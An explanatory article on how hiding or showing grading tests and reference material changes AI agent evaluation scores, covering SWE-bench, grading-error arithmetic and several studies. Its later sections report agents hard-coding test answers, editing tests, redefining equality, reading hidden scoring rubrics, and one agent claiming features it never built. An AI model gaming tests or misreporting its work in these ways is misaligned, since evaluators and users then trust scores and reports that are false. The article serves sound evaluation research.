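# Withholding test suites and reference material in agent evaluations: effects on measured capability and validity

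## What an agent evaluation shows and what it hides

An agent evaluation measures what an AI agent can do on a task that takes many steps. The *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line and a file editor. Software called the *harness* gives the agent its task and tools, sets its limits, and grades the result. Developers use the scores to compare models and track progress, and sometimes to judge risk. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) treats such a score as one sign of how far a model can act on its own.

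Nearly every agent evaluation withholds something from the agent, especially the tests that grade its work. As in a school exam, an agent that has the answers can copy them, and one that knows the exact questions can prepare only for those. But an evaluator can also withhold too much. If the tests check for something the task never mentions, a capable agent fails because it lacks information, and its score is too low. The meaning of a score therefore depends partly on what the agent could see while it worked. Most of the evidence on this comes from programming tasks, because software tests run automatically and an evaluator can change what the agent sees without changing the task.

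### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how an agent evaluation is built. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, and its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub users report bugs or request features by opening an *issue*. A programmer answers with a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues looked for merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, then split each one in two. The changes to test files became the *grading tests*, the automated checks that decide whether a submission counts as correct. The remaining changes became the *reference solution*, the known correct answer, which SWE-bench calls the gold patch.

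One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that a function named `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because a variable was "referenced before assignment". The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's whole folder of code) as it stood before the repair. A maintainer would have had roughly the same information, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* An agent might find the function, reproduce the crash, and change the code so that the variable always has a value before the function reads it. It then submits a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. A patch can be as small as the sample in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, which adds one name to a list of errors that another SymPy function catches.

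Now the harness takes over. It restores the original repository, installs the project, adds the grading tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Two groups count:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the reference solution went in and passed afterwards. They check the repair itself. For `kernS` there is one line of test code, which asserts that the function turns the text from the issue into the right expression.
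- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after the reference solution. They catch a patch that repairs the reported bug and breaks something else.

The agent's patch must pass every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, with no partial credit, and a test that produces no result counts as a failure. The harness ignores tests that failed even with the reference solution. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test often determines whether the agent is judged to have fixed the reported problem.

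Newer harnesses keep the same parts and separate them more cleanly. *Task Structure*, from the agent evaluation framework Harbor, describes a task as a folder containing an instruction, a definition of the computing environment, a test script and, optionally, a solution. The harness copies the tests into the environment at run time, and the test script writes a reward to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The task's developer can check that the task is solvable by running the stored solution with a stand-in called the Oracle agent. One line in a configuration file controls internet access.

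Somebody chose the setting, and that choice can change the score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the score as an output of both the harness and the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly argues that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the tools around it together. Anthropic calls the part that runs and grades the tasks the "evaluation harness" and the part that lets the model act the "agent harness" or "scaffold". Here, "harness" refers to both.

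### What an evaluator can show or hide

The *information condition* of an evaluation is everything the agent can see, run and reach while it works. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the evaluation as including the scoring procedure, the resources an agent can inspect, the tools it can call, the state it can change and the feedback it gets. For a programming task, eight items cover most of the choices about what the agent can access.

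| Item | Why an evaluator hides it | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Task text, in part | Later discussion of a problem often contains the solution. | It loses requirements that people settled only in that discussion. |
| Grading tests | An agent that reads the tests can write code that satisfies them and does nothing more. | It loses the most exact statement of what counts as correct. |
| Test results | Repeated pass-or-fail reports let an agent find the expected answers by trial and error. | It loses the chance to notice a failure and repair it. |
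| Reference solution | Copying it takes no problem-solving. | It loses the names and conventions that the tests may assume. |
| Documentation | A manual may explain the very thing the agent has to work out. | It loses facts about formats and interfaces that an engineer would look up. |
| Source code | If the task is to rebuild a program, its source is the answer. | It loses the surest guide to how the program behaves in unusual cases. |
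| Version history | A later entry may contain the repair. | It loses the record of why earlier programmers wrote the code as they did. |
| Web | The issue, the repair and the tests may all be public. | It loses current manuals and other people's reports of the same error. |

Most items in the table can be withheld in part. SWE-bench's task text, for instance, includes issue comments posted before the first commit of the fix, but omits later ones because they could give away the solution. Jimenez and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received exactly the files that the reference solution had edited. They considered it less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files need changing.

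Tests can also be partly hidden. *Hidden tests* are grading tests that the agent can neither read nor run while it works. *Visible tests* are tests that it can read, run or get results from, so an agent that sees only "3 of 10 passed" has visible tests. SWE-bench hides its tests only partly. It withholds the fail-to-pass tests, but many pass-to-pass tests come from the project's existing test suite, which is in the repository the agent receives. Unless the harness removes these tests, the agent can run them, though it does not know which ones will count.

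The usual argument for hiding test cases from agents is that it makes *reward hacking*, or getting the score without doing the task as intended, much less likely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives this as the benefit in its *Research Update* (2025). Hacking is still possible, though. The fail-to-pass test for `kernS` uses the same input that the issue quotes, so an agent could write a patch that recognises that text, returns the right answer for it, and still crashes on other inputs of the same kind. The patch would pass even though the agent had never seen the test. A second test with a different fraction would expose the trick. *Held-out tests* are hidden tests that do this by checking the same behaviour as visible tests on different inputs.

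Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear from the task description. An agent can then in principle pass tests it has never seen, as a programmer can when working from a good specification. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a task that does not meet this standard. Its public description asks for support for two file formats, JSON and CSV, but the grading tests also require YAML, so an agent that does everything the description asks for fails. A task is *underspecified* when its grading tests require something that nobody could reasonably infer from what the agent has.

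Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. A programmer who fixes a bug often writes a new function, and the accompanying tests call it by a name that someone who has only the issue cannot guess. The team tried to discard tasks whose tests depended on newly invented names, reasoning that such tasks might be impossible even for human developers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents some that remained in the benchmark.

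An evaluator also cannot hide everything. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen a task or its solution during training. This is called *contamination*, and no harness setting can undo it. The agent may also find the answer during the run, which is called a *run-time leak*. The repository copies that Jimenez and colleagues made include each project's complete version history, so the reference solution can be in the same folder as the bug unless the harness removes the later entries. A task's *reference material* is anything informative apart from its text and its tests, including version history, the web, documentation and source code. Each of these can contain both ordinary help and the answer.

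### How grading errors enter the score

Grading tests can produce two kinds of error. A *false rejection* occurs when the tests fail a correct solution, like the program in the file-format case that handled JSON and CSV exactly as the description specified. A *false acceptance* occurs when they pass a wrong, incomplete or copied solution, like the `kernS` patch that works for only one input. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that accepting bad work inflates the scores of poor systems, while rejecting good work deflates scores.

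A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let *c* be the true solve rate, the share of tasks that the agent really solves, as a careful reviewer with full information would judge it. Let *b* be the false rejection rate, the share of correct solutions that the tests fail. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of all other submissions that the tests pass. Then

observed pass rate = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

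The left-hand term counts correct solutions that pass grading, and the right-hand term counts incorrect ones that pass. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for language models that grade other models' answers, and traces the method of correcting for grading errors to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

In a hypothetical evaluation with hidden tests, an agent correctly solves 60% of its tasks (c = 0.60). The tests fail 20% of its correct solutions (b = 0.20) and pass 5% of its incorrect ones (a = 0.05). The observed pass rate is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.50, ten percentage points below the true solve rate.

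Suppose the same agent can now see the tests, which can change all three quantities. The agent can read requirements from the tests and use them to catch its own mistakes, so c might rise to 0.70. It can match the names and formats the tests require, so b might fall to 0.05. It can also fit its code to the particular checks, so a might rise to 0.25. With these numbers, which are also invented, the observed pass rate becomes 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.74.

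The score rose by 24 points, from 0.50 to 0.74, while the true solve rate c rose by 10. If only c had changed, the score would have reached 0.575. With only the change in b (fewer unfair failures), it would have reached 0.59, and with only the change in a (more undeserved passes), 0.58. Each change accounts for about a third of the rise, but this can't be worked out from the two scores alone. Very different agents can also get the same score. A true solve rate of 0.90 with a = 0.20 and b = 0.20 gives 0.74, as does a true solve rate of 0.60 with a = 0.425 and b = 0.05.

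A score can be right by accident when the tests' errors cancel out. If 60% of submissions are correct (c = 0.60), and the tests reject 20% of the correct ones (b = 0.20) and accept 30% of the incorrect ones (a = 0.30), the observed pass rate is exactly 60%, although the tests have misjudged 24% of the submissions.

An evaluator who knows a and b can work backwards and recover the true solve rate:

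c = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the hidden-test numbers this gives (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60, as it should. But the harness reports neither a nor b. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* explains that the grader would have to detect its own errors. These errors have to be measured independently, which Chen and colleagues do with a smaller sample that people have also graded. Such a sample is valid only for the information condition it came from. If showing the tests changes what kinds of wrong code an agent writes, an error rate measured with the tests hidden no longer applies.

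### Construct validity

Correcting for grading errors does not establish what the agent was solving. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that its publisher claims to measure. According to Shao and colleagues, it requires success to depend on the capability being measured. If an agent can get full marks without using that capability, a high score is weak evidence that the agent has it.

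Whether an agent's way of reaching a solution is acceptable depends on what the evaluation is used to claim. Reading files in the repository is a normal part of repairing software, and Shao and colleagues treat it that way. But reading a reference solution stored in the same repository changes what the evaluation measures, even though the agent may use the same command in both cases and break no rule in either.

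The same goes for showing the tests. If a publisher claims that an agent can repair bugs from users' reports, the evaluator has good reason to hide the tests, provided that the report contains what they require, because users rarely attach the tests used to judge the repair. But if the claim is that the agent can write code to fit an existing test suite, as programmers also do, the tests are part of the assignment. Hiding them would make the task different and harder, and a low score would be weak evidence about the claimed ability.

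## How seeing the grading tests changes scores and code

An agent that can see the grading tests may get three kinds of help from them. The tests serve as a *specification* of what the code should return or which error it should raise, usually a more exact one than the task text. If the agent can run them, they also provide *feedback*, since a failure means the work is unfinished. Finally, they give the agent a *target*, because it can try to pass them instead of doing the task.

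An agent that sees the grading tests can use them as a specification or as feedback, and either use can raise the true solve rate. Using them as a specification can also lower the false rejection rate. If the agent treats the tests as a target and stops working as soon as they pass, the false acceptance rate rises.

Tests can give an agent a specification, feedback and a target, and an evaluator can supply some of these without the others. An agent that can read a test but not run it gets no feedback. An agent that sees only test names and pass-or-fail results gets feedback and a target, but very little specification. So two studies that both compare scores "with and without tests" may be measuring different things.

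### Tests as text

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, tried five versions of a prompt on the 148 tasks in the hard subset of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python programming problems. The tasks come with 854 individual tests. One prompt contained only the task description, another added all the tests, and a third added about half of them. The last two matched the two prompts with tests but added the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code". The study used five small models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered a single prompt and could not run code, so the tests gave them no feedback.

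The table shows pass@1, the percentage of tasks on which a single attempt passes every test.

| Model | No tests | Half the tests | Half, with the order not to use them | All tests | All, with the order not to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 29.7 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
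| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

All five models more than doubled their scores when they saw all the tests. They also solved more tasks in one attempt with the tests visible than in five attempts without them. The five-attempt scores were only 29.1% to 37.2%, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Telling the models not to use the tests barely changed their scores. With all the tests in the prompt, four of the five models did slightly better when told not to use them. The instruction did change the code. When Ministral-8B had all the tests, its programs differed from its no-test programs by about 41 lines on average. When the prompt also forbade using the tests, the difference fell to about 18 lines, with the same gain in score. Ben Sghaier and colleagues do not present this instruction as a realistic way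 to work, but the result means that an evaluator who leaves the tests in view and asks a model to ignore them has not run a hidden-test evaluation.

The half-test prompts help to show whether tests raise scores by clarifying the specification or by giving the model a target to fit. A solution still had to pass the tests left out of the prompt, so code that merely fitted the visible ones would often have failed. Yet for every model, showing half the tests produced 60% to 64% of the gain from showing all of them. Much of what the models learned from the visible tests must therefore have helped with the hidden ones too, as knowledge of a required format or error message would.

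To find out what the models were doing, Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the code for more than 30 tasks and sorted the reactions into four strategies:

- *Refinement* was the most common. Task 1137 asks for a program that extracts data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model assumed that a local file meant an ordinary path on the computer. With them, the models switched to addresses that begin with `file://`, which is what the tests use.
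- *Hard-coding* put pieces of a test into the solution. Task 985 requires an exception when some data is missing. OpenCoder-8B got this right with half the tests. With all of them it wrote code that filled in an empty dictionary, just like one in the additional tests, and the exception never occurred.
- *Quick and dirty programming* passed the tests with less care for structure. For task 310, Phi-4 split its program into four helper functions when it had no tests, and used at most one when it had some. Both versions passed.
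- *No adaptation* was usual on easy tasks such as simulating dice rolls, where the models wrote much the same correct program under every prompt.

The `file://` case complicates the headline result. A program that accepts an ordinary path is a reasonable answer to the task description, but it fails the tests. When the models saw the tests and switched, the false rejection rate fell, though it is hard to argue that they had become better at programming. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its descriptions, and that some require an exact error message. An unknown part of the doubling therefore came from the tests supplying requirements that the descriptions left out.

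Seeing the tests also did some harm. For each model, between 32 and 49 of the 854 tests went from pass to fail, while between 213 and 230 went from fail to pass. These figures should not be applied to current agents, which can explore a repository, run its code and try again. The four strategies come from tasks that the researchers picked because the outputs differed sharply, so their reading shows that each strategy occurs, but not how often.

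### Human-written tests that the agent can run

Agents with tools also gain a lot from seeing the tests. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three SWE-bench-style benchmarks. They put each task's fail-to-pass tests into the repository and gave the agent the tests' names, source code and the command to run them. Success on bug repairs rose from 23.2% to 67.3%, and on new features from 13.3% to 59.5%.

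In separate runs the agent instead got the list of pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, and the command for running them. That added only 1.5 to 6.0 points, depending on the type of task. When a benchmark advertises "visible tests", it matters which kind are shown, because the old tests describe a program the agent can already see, while the new tests describe the requested change.

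When the agents could see the new tests, they also had less to find out, so they opened an average of 4.4 files per task instead of 8.0 and ran test commands 4.7 times instead of 11.5.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built for agents that can see the tests. It follows test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. One component reads the failing tests and proposes a patch. The system then runs the tests, and for each one that still fails, another component steps through the program with a debugger and reports the cause. The first component uses these reports to propose the next patch, for up to ten rounds.

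On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people screened for solvability, TDFlow solved 94.3% when given the human-written tests. When it had to write its own tests from the issue, it solved 68.0%. Han and colleagues conclude that models can already write code that passes good tests, and that the obstacle is writing the tests. They point out that on tasks where every test TDFlow wrote was valid, it solved 93.3%.

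Two things weaken that conclusion. First, a model probably best understands the tasks for which it can write valid tests, so we would expect a high success rate on them. Second, 68.0% is a poor estimate of ordinary performance with hidden tests. TDFlow cannot revise its tests once it has them, so it keeps working from any that are wrong, and other systems without access to the human tests did better. The 26-point difference therefore overstates the effect of visibility alone.

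Visible tests also help some harnesses more than others. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, Han and colleagues gave the human-written tests to TDFlow and four existing systems, all running GPT-4.1. TDFlow solved 88.8%, and the others solved between 47.8% and 61.0%. The best of the four, Agentless, could generate up to 40 patches and pick one that passed the grading tests. TDFlow's figure excludes 22 tasks that it could not run. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 82%, still well above the others. Part of the advantage seems to come from how TDFlow uses test failures. In its SWE-bench Verified runs, removing the debugging component cut the score from 94.3% to 87.2% with the tests unchanged.

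In both studies the visible tests were the grading tests, so an agent could know its result before submitting. Code that did nothing except satisfy those tests would also score well. Han and colleagues had three programmers inspect all 800 runs that used human-written tests. They found seven cases of test hacking and counted them as failures. Li and colleagues inspected 50 patches themselves, had GPT-5 label the rest, and found no test hacking. Deliberate exploitation therefore explains very little of these gains. Neither inspection measured whether the other patches would also work on inputs outside the tests.

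### Separating specification from feedback

To find out what agents gained from the new tests, Li and colleagues replaced each test's source code with a plain-language summary of what the feature should do, with no code or assertions (the lines that compare a result with the expected one). The contribution of the tests fell by only 4%. This suggests that nearly all the benefit comes from knowing what the change requires, which an evaluator could provide in a better task description. If the agents could still run the original tests, though, some of the remaining benefit came from the feedback they got by running them.

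A test that a model writes for itself gives it feedback and a target, but contains no requirement that the model did not already know or guess. If feedback and a target were enough, such a test should help nearly as much as a human-written one. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, took an agent that normally writes its own quick test for a reported bug and replaced that step with each of three specialised test-writing tools. All versions used GPT-5.4. The original agent resolved 74 of 100 issues, and the versions with the specialised tools resolved 71, 71 and 73. With 100 issues these differences may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

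Li and colleagues also found that a model improved by at most 4 points when it wrote down its own findings about a task, such as a test or the place to edit, and then used them to solve it. But a weaker model improved by 19 to 28 points when it used tests written by a stronger model, which had understood the task better.

Feedback can still be useful, but self-written tests often provide poor feedback because their verdicts are wrong. In the same study, only 20.5% of these tests fully reproduced the reported problem, and 55.5% missed some cases.

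Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly, with correct verdicts and no specification. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every request, and normally the agent doesn't see the results. In a variant, after each failed request the agent got a single message that verification had failed and one chance to repair its work. Across ten models, the average share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. A fresh start on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain did not come just from having another try.

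Agents that were told only that something was wrong broke previously passing tests more often, possibly because they made more speculative changes. The share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of failed requests that agents repaired rose from 30% after one rejection to between 54% and 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without detail, because a test's name gives the agent a little of the specification along with the verdict.

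### When the tests replace the assignment

An agent can deliver the wrong thing by working toward a test, even when it isn't trying to cheat. Guo and colleagues describe a case from Django, a web framework. A user reported that Django's administration pages displayed Chinese characters as escape codes. The fault appeared both in the form for editing a value and on the page for reading it, and separate pieces of code produced them. The agent read the issue, which described the whole problem, but one of the test-writing tools had generated a valid test that covered only the editing form. The agent repaired the form, saw the test pass and submitted, although the other page still showed escape codes.

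In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) observed this on a much larger task. As in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, the agent had to reproduce existing software. The original was a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of interface components for the web framework React. The agent had to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a rival framework, with the complete React source code as its specification. The 222 grading tests operated the finished table in a browser.

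The study tested two commercial agents, both versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each agent did three runs under each of three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them as often as it liked but was instructed to treat them "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third kept this access but dropped that instruction and loosened some others. Even with access, the agent saw only test names, such as "sort arrow moves to clicked column", and whether each test passed. The React code already defined the correct behaviour, so the tests provided feedback and a target but added almost nothing to the specification.

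| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed in each run | Parts bypassed or missing | GPT-5.5: tests passed in each run | Parts bypassed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests available, with caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests available, without caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

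The library audit, reported in the columns headed "Parts bypassed or missing", is evidence that access to the tests did not turn an incomplete product into a finished one, although the scores suggest it did. A browser test can't click on a library, so it has to run on a demonstration page that uses the library. If the agent writes the sorting code into the demonstration page itself, the sorting tests pass whether or not the library can sort.

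Ma and colleagues checked whether each product's library contained working code for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demonstration page called that code. In seven of the twelve runs with tests available, at least one of these four parts failed the audit. In twelve instances, the page used its own copy instead of the library's working version. In eight more, the library had no working version. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among its finished components.

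To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled library code and ran the tests again. If the page depends on the library for resizing, emptying the library's resizing function should break the resizing tests. In one Claude run, this reduced the number of passing tests from 29 to 17. In a GPT-5.5 run with the same perfect score, all 29 still passed because the page was using its own copy. Disabling any of the twelve ignored parts left the test results unchanged.

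These are false acceptances by the standard of the written task, which asked for reusable building blocks and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demonstration. The agents had not read the tests' source code or tampered with the grading, and each test result was correct about the page. But the tests did not check for reusable building blocks, which were the main point of the task.

One run suggests that access to the tests alone was not the cause. A GPT-5.5 agent that had access read the help text for the test command but never ran a test. It built a genuine library in about nine minutes and stopped. The library passed 161 tests, which is in the same range as the libraries built without access, and all four of its parts were sound. This was a single short run, though, and another possible explanation is that an agent that does less work has fewer opportunities to go wrong.

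A flaw in the comparison between conditions affects the measured size of the gain. No agent without test access built a suitable demonstration page, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each of those libraries in order to score it. They scored the runs that used the tests on the agents' own pages. The scores of 148 to 189 therefore measure the libraries, while 221 and 222 measure pages that may not use a library. If the researchers had attached every library to a page of their own, the runs with missing parts would presumably have scored much lower. Claude also worked for 65 to 221 minutes with the tests, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them, so some of its real improvement may have come from persistence, which the failing tests encouraged. The study covers one task and two agents. It shows that an agent can get a perfect score without building the required product, but doesn't estimate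 how often this happens.

### Whether comparisons survive

Even if visible tests shift scores this much, rankings and differences stay meaningful as long as all scores shift equally. This happened in an experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, who tested whether agents find it harder to build on their own code than on code by human developers. They gave a model the same new request on two codebases that had passed all the tests so far, one written by the model and one by people.

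Cuadron and Gupta ran this comparison twice, once with the tests for earlier, completed requests in the repository and once without them. The tests for the new request stayed hidden both times. The visible tests raised success by 4 to 5 points on either foundation for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the two models with clean runs in both versions. The gap between foundations did not measurably change. Across four models, it shifted by −0.4 to +1.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The gain from visible tests falls within the 1.5 to 6.0 points that Li and colleagues measured for old tests. Cuadron and Gupta attribute it to protection against breaking earlier work and to the names and conventions that the old tests reveal.

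Success rates differed by 4 to 5 points between the versions with visible and hidden tests, but the gap between the two sides of the comparison supported the same conclusion in both versions. The design made this agreement likely. The same model received the same tests on both sides, so any help from the tests was available to both. Success was also already around 93% to 95% with the tests hidden, which left little room for one side to gain more than the other.

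Showing agents the tests can change how different models compare, because some models gain more from the tests than others. In the experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, Phi-4 was slightly behind Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-5-nano without the tests, but 4 to 5.5 points ahead of them when all the tests were visible. In the Angular experiment, Claude's libraries passed about 15 more tests on average than GPT-5.5's when neither agent had access to the tests. Once the agents used the tests, both scored 221 or 222, but their libraries still differed. Across each agent's six runs with tests available, Ma and colleagues found that 4 of 24 parts were bypassed or missing for Claude, compared with 16 of 24 for GPT-5.5.

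## Exploited tests, held-out tests and limited feedback

The `kernS` patch that works for only one input is one of several ways to pass a test without doing the task. Suppose an agent has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The task description includes the whole rule. The agent can also see three tests, with expected answers of "no" for 2023, "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 1900.

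The crudest way to pass is to hard-code the answers for the three years instead of writing a rule. A *special case* is harder to spot. The agent writes a rule that works for most years, finds that it fails for 1900, and adds a line for that year alone. If the agent can write to the test files, it can instead change the expected answer to whatever its function returns. If its code runs in the same environment as the grader, it may also be able to interfere with the grading, for example by changing how the software compares two values.

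An agent can exploit a benchmark's tests without any skill at the task. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports on an agent that scored between 73% and 100% on eight well-known benchmarks by exploiting their harnesses, without solving any of the tasks. This shows that such exploits are possible, but not how often ordinary agents use them. An ordinary benchmark can't show that either, because a program that exploits the tests gets the same score as one that does the task.

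### Tasks where every pass is a violation

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description. Each task has two versions. The *one-off* version changes a single expected value, so that a function whose correct answer is 2 has to return 3 to pass. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds a second that expects a different result for the same input.

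Zhong and colleagues instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeys scores 0%, so they call the pass rate the cheating rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also ran the reference solution and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discarded any task where either one passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. The 103 contest problems had no standard solutions to check against. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

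On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 (an earlier OpenAI reasoning model) 49%. Under the same strict instructions, pass rates were much lower on the contest problems, with GPT-5 passing only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy.

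The methods differed by developer. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 spread their passes over four methods: editing tests, special-casing the test inputs, redefining equality so that comparisons always succeed, and counting earlier calls so that the same input can produce different outputs.

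The researchers then varied the information condition and the instructions.

| Change | Passes on impossible tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Nearly zero | Scores fall |
| Make the tests read-only | Editing no longer works, but the other methods do | Scores recover |
| Stricter prompt, contest problems | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%; o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
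| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not compared |
| Allow several submissions | Average rises from 33% to 38% | Average rises from 80% to 83% |
| Let the agent abort and call for a human | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%; o3 from 49% to 12%; much less change for Opus 4.1 | Small fall |

The result for hidden tests is almost guaranteed, since an agent can't fit its code to a contradiction it has never seen. It shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to exploit them, but not whether the agent would still do so if it could. The abort option is more informative about that. GPT-5 passed far fewer impossible tasks once it had another way to finish, which suggests that many of its violations came from having to keep submitting.

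Some of these passes may not be misconduct. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, argue that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even when it breaks an instruction. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, similarly point out that inconsistent tests can prompt an agent to make a repair and disclose it. This objection applies most strongly to the Claude figures, because those passes were mainly edits to tests. It applies much less to an object that GPT-5 designed to count as equal to any text. In both cases, the rates describe broken tasks, so 76% is not the share of ordinary SWE-bench passes that are fraudulent.

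Gabor and colleagues worked mostly with solvable problems. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agents could edit the test cases and the testing script. On the 145 problems with sound tests, explicit hacking was rare. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded test cases in 0.7% of its submissions and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, while Google's Gemini CLI modified the testing files in 0.7%. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these, Codex hard-coded answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast is large. Tests that reject correct programs seem to lead agents to submit incorrect ones that pass, since an agent whose correct program keeps failing has little left to try except fitting the test.

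### Visible scoring functions and newer models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares how often an early version of o3 hacked on two collections of tasks. METR found hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, occurring in roughly 30% of runs. The agent could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of doing so.

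This is weaker evidence about visibility than the ratio suggests. As METR notes, RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they ran in a different harness. The searches for hacking differed too. For RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected unusually high scores and then examined every run in the three task families where they had found hacking. For HCAST, they relied on another model to flag suspicious runs, and they warn that it may have missed some. Part of the gap could therefore come from the more thorough search of RE-Bench runs.

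A later experiment also suggests that a visible grader may affect a model's behavior. Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed, hackable tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model still refused ordinary requests to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its environment. It complied when the environment contained a clearly visible grader and the prompt included a statement that the model would be graded. The prompt and the grader changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

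More recent models differ in how often they hack. On impossible coding problems, *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own testing, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in September 2026 on assignments where the context makes clear that the agent should do its own work. The overall cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1, 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for Grok 4.7. Most of these environments contain a planted answer instead of a visible test. The closest to a visible scorer is a drawing competition in which a configuration file gives the location of the hidden scoring rubric. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never read the rubric, but Fable 5.1 read it in 90% of its runs, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash read it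 every time. Putting a grading file in a folder that the task doesn't mention therefore doesn't reliably keep agents from reading it.

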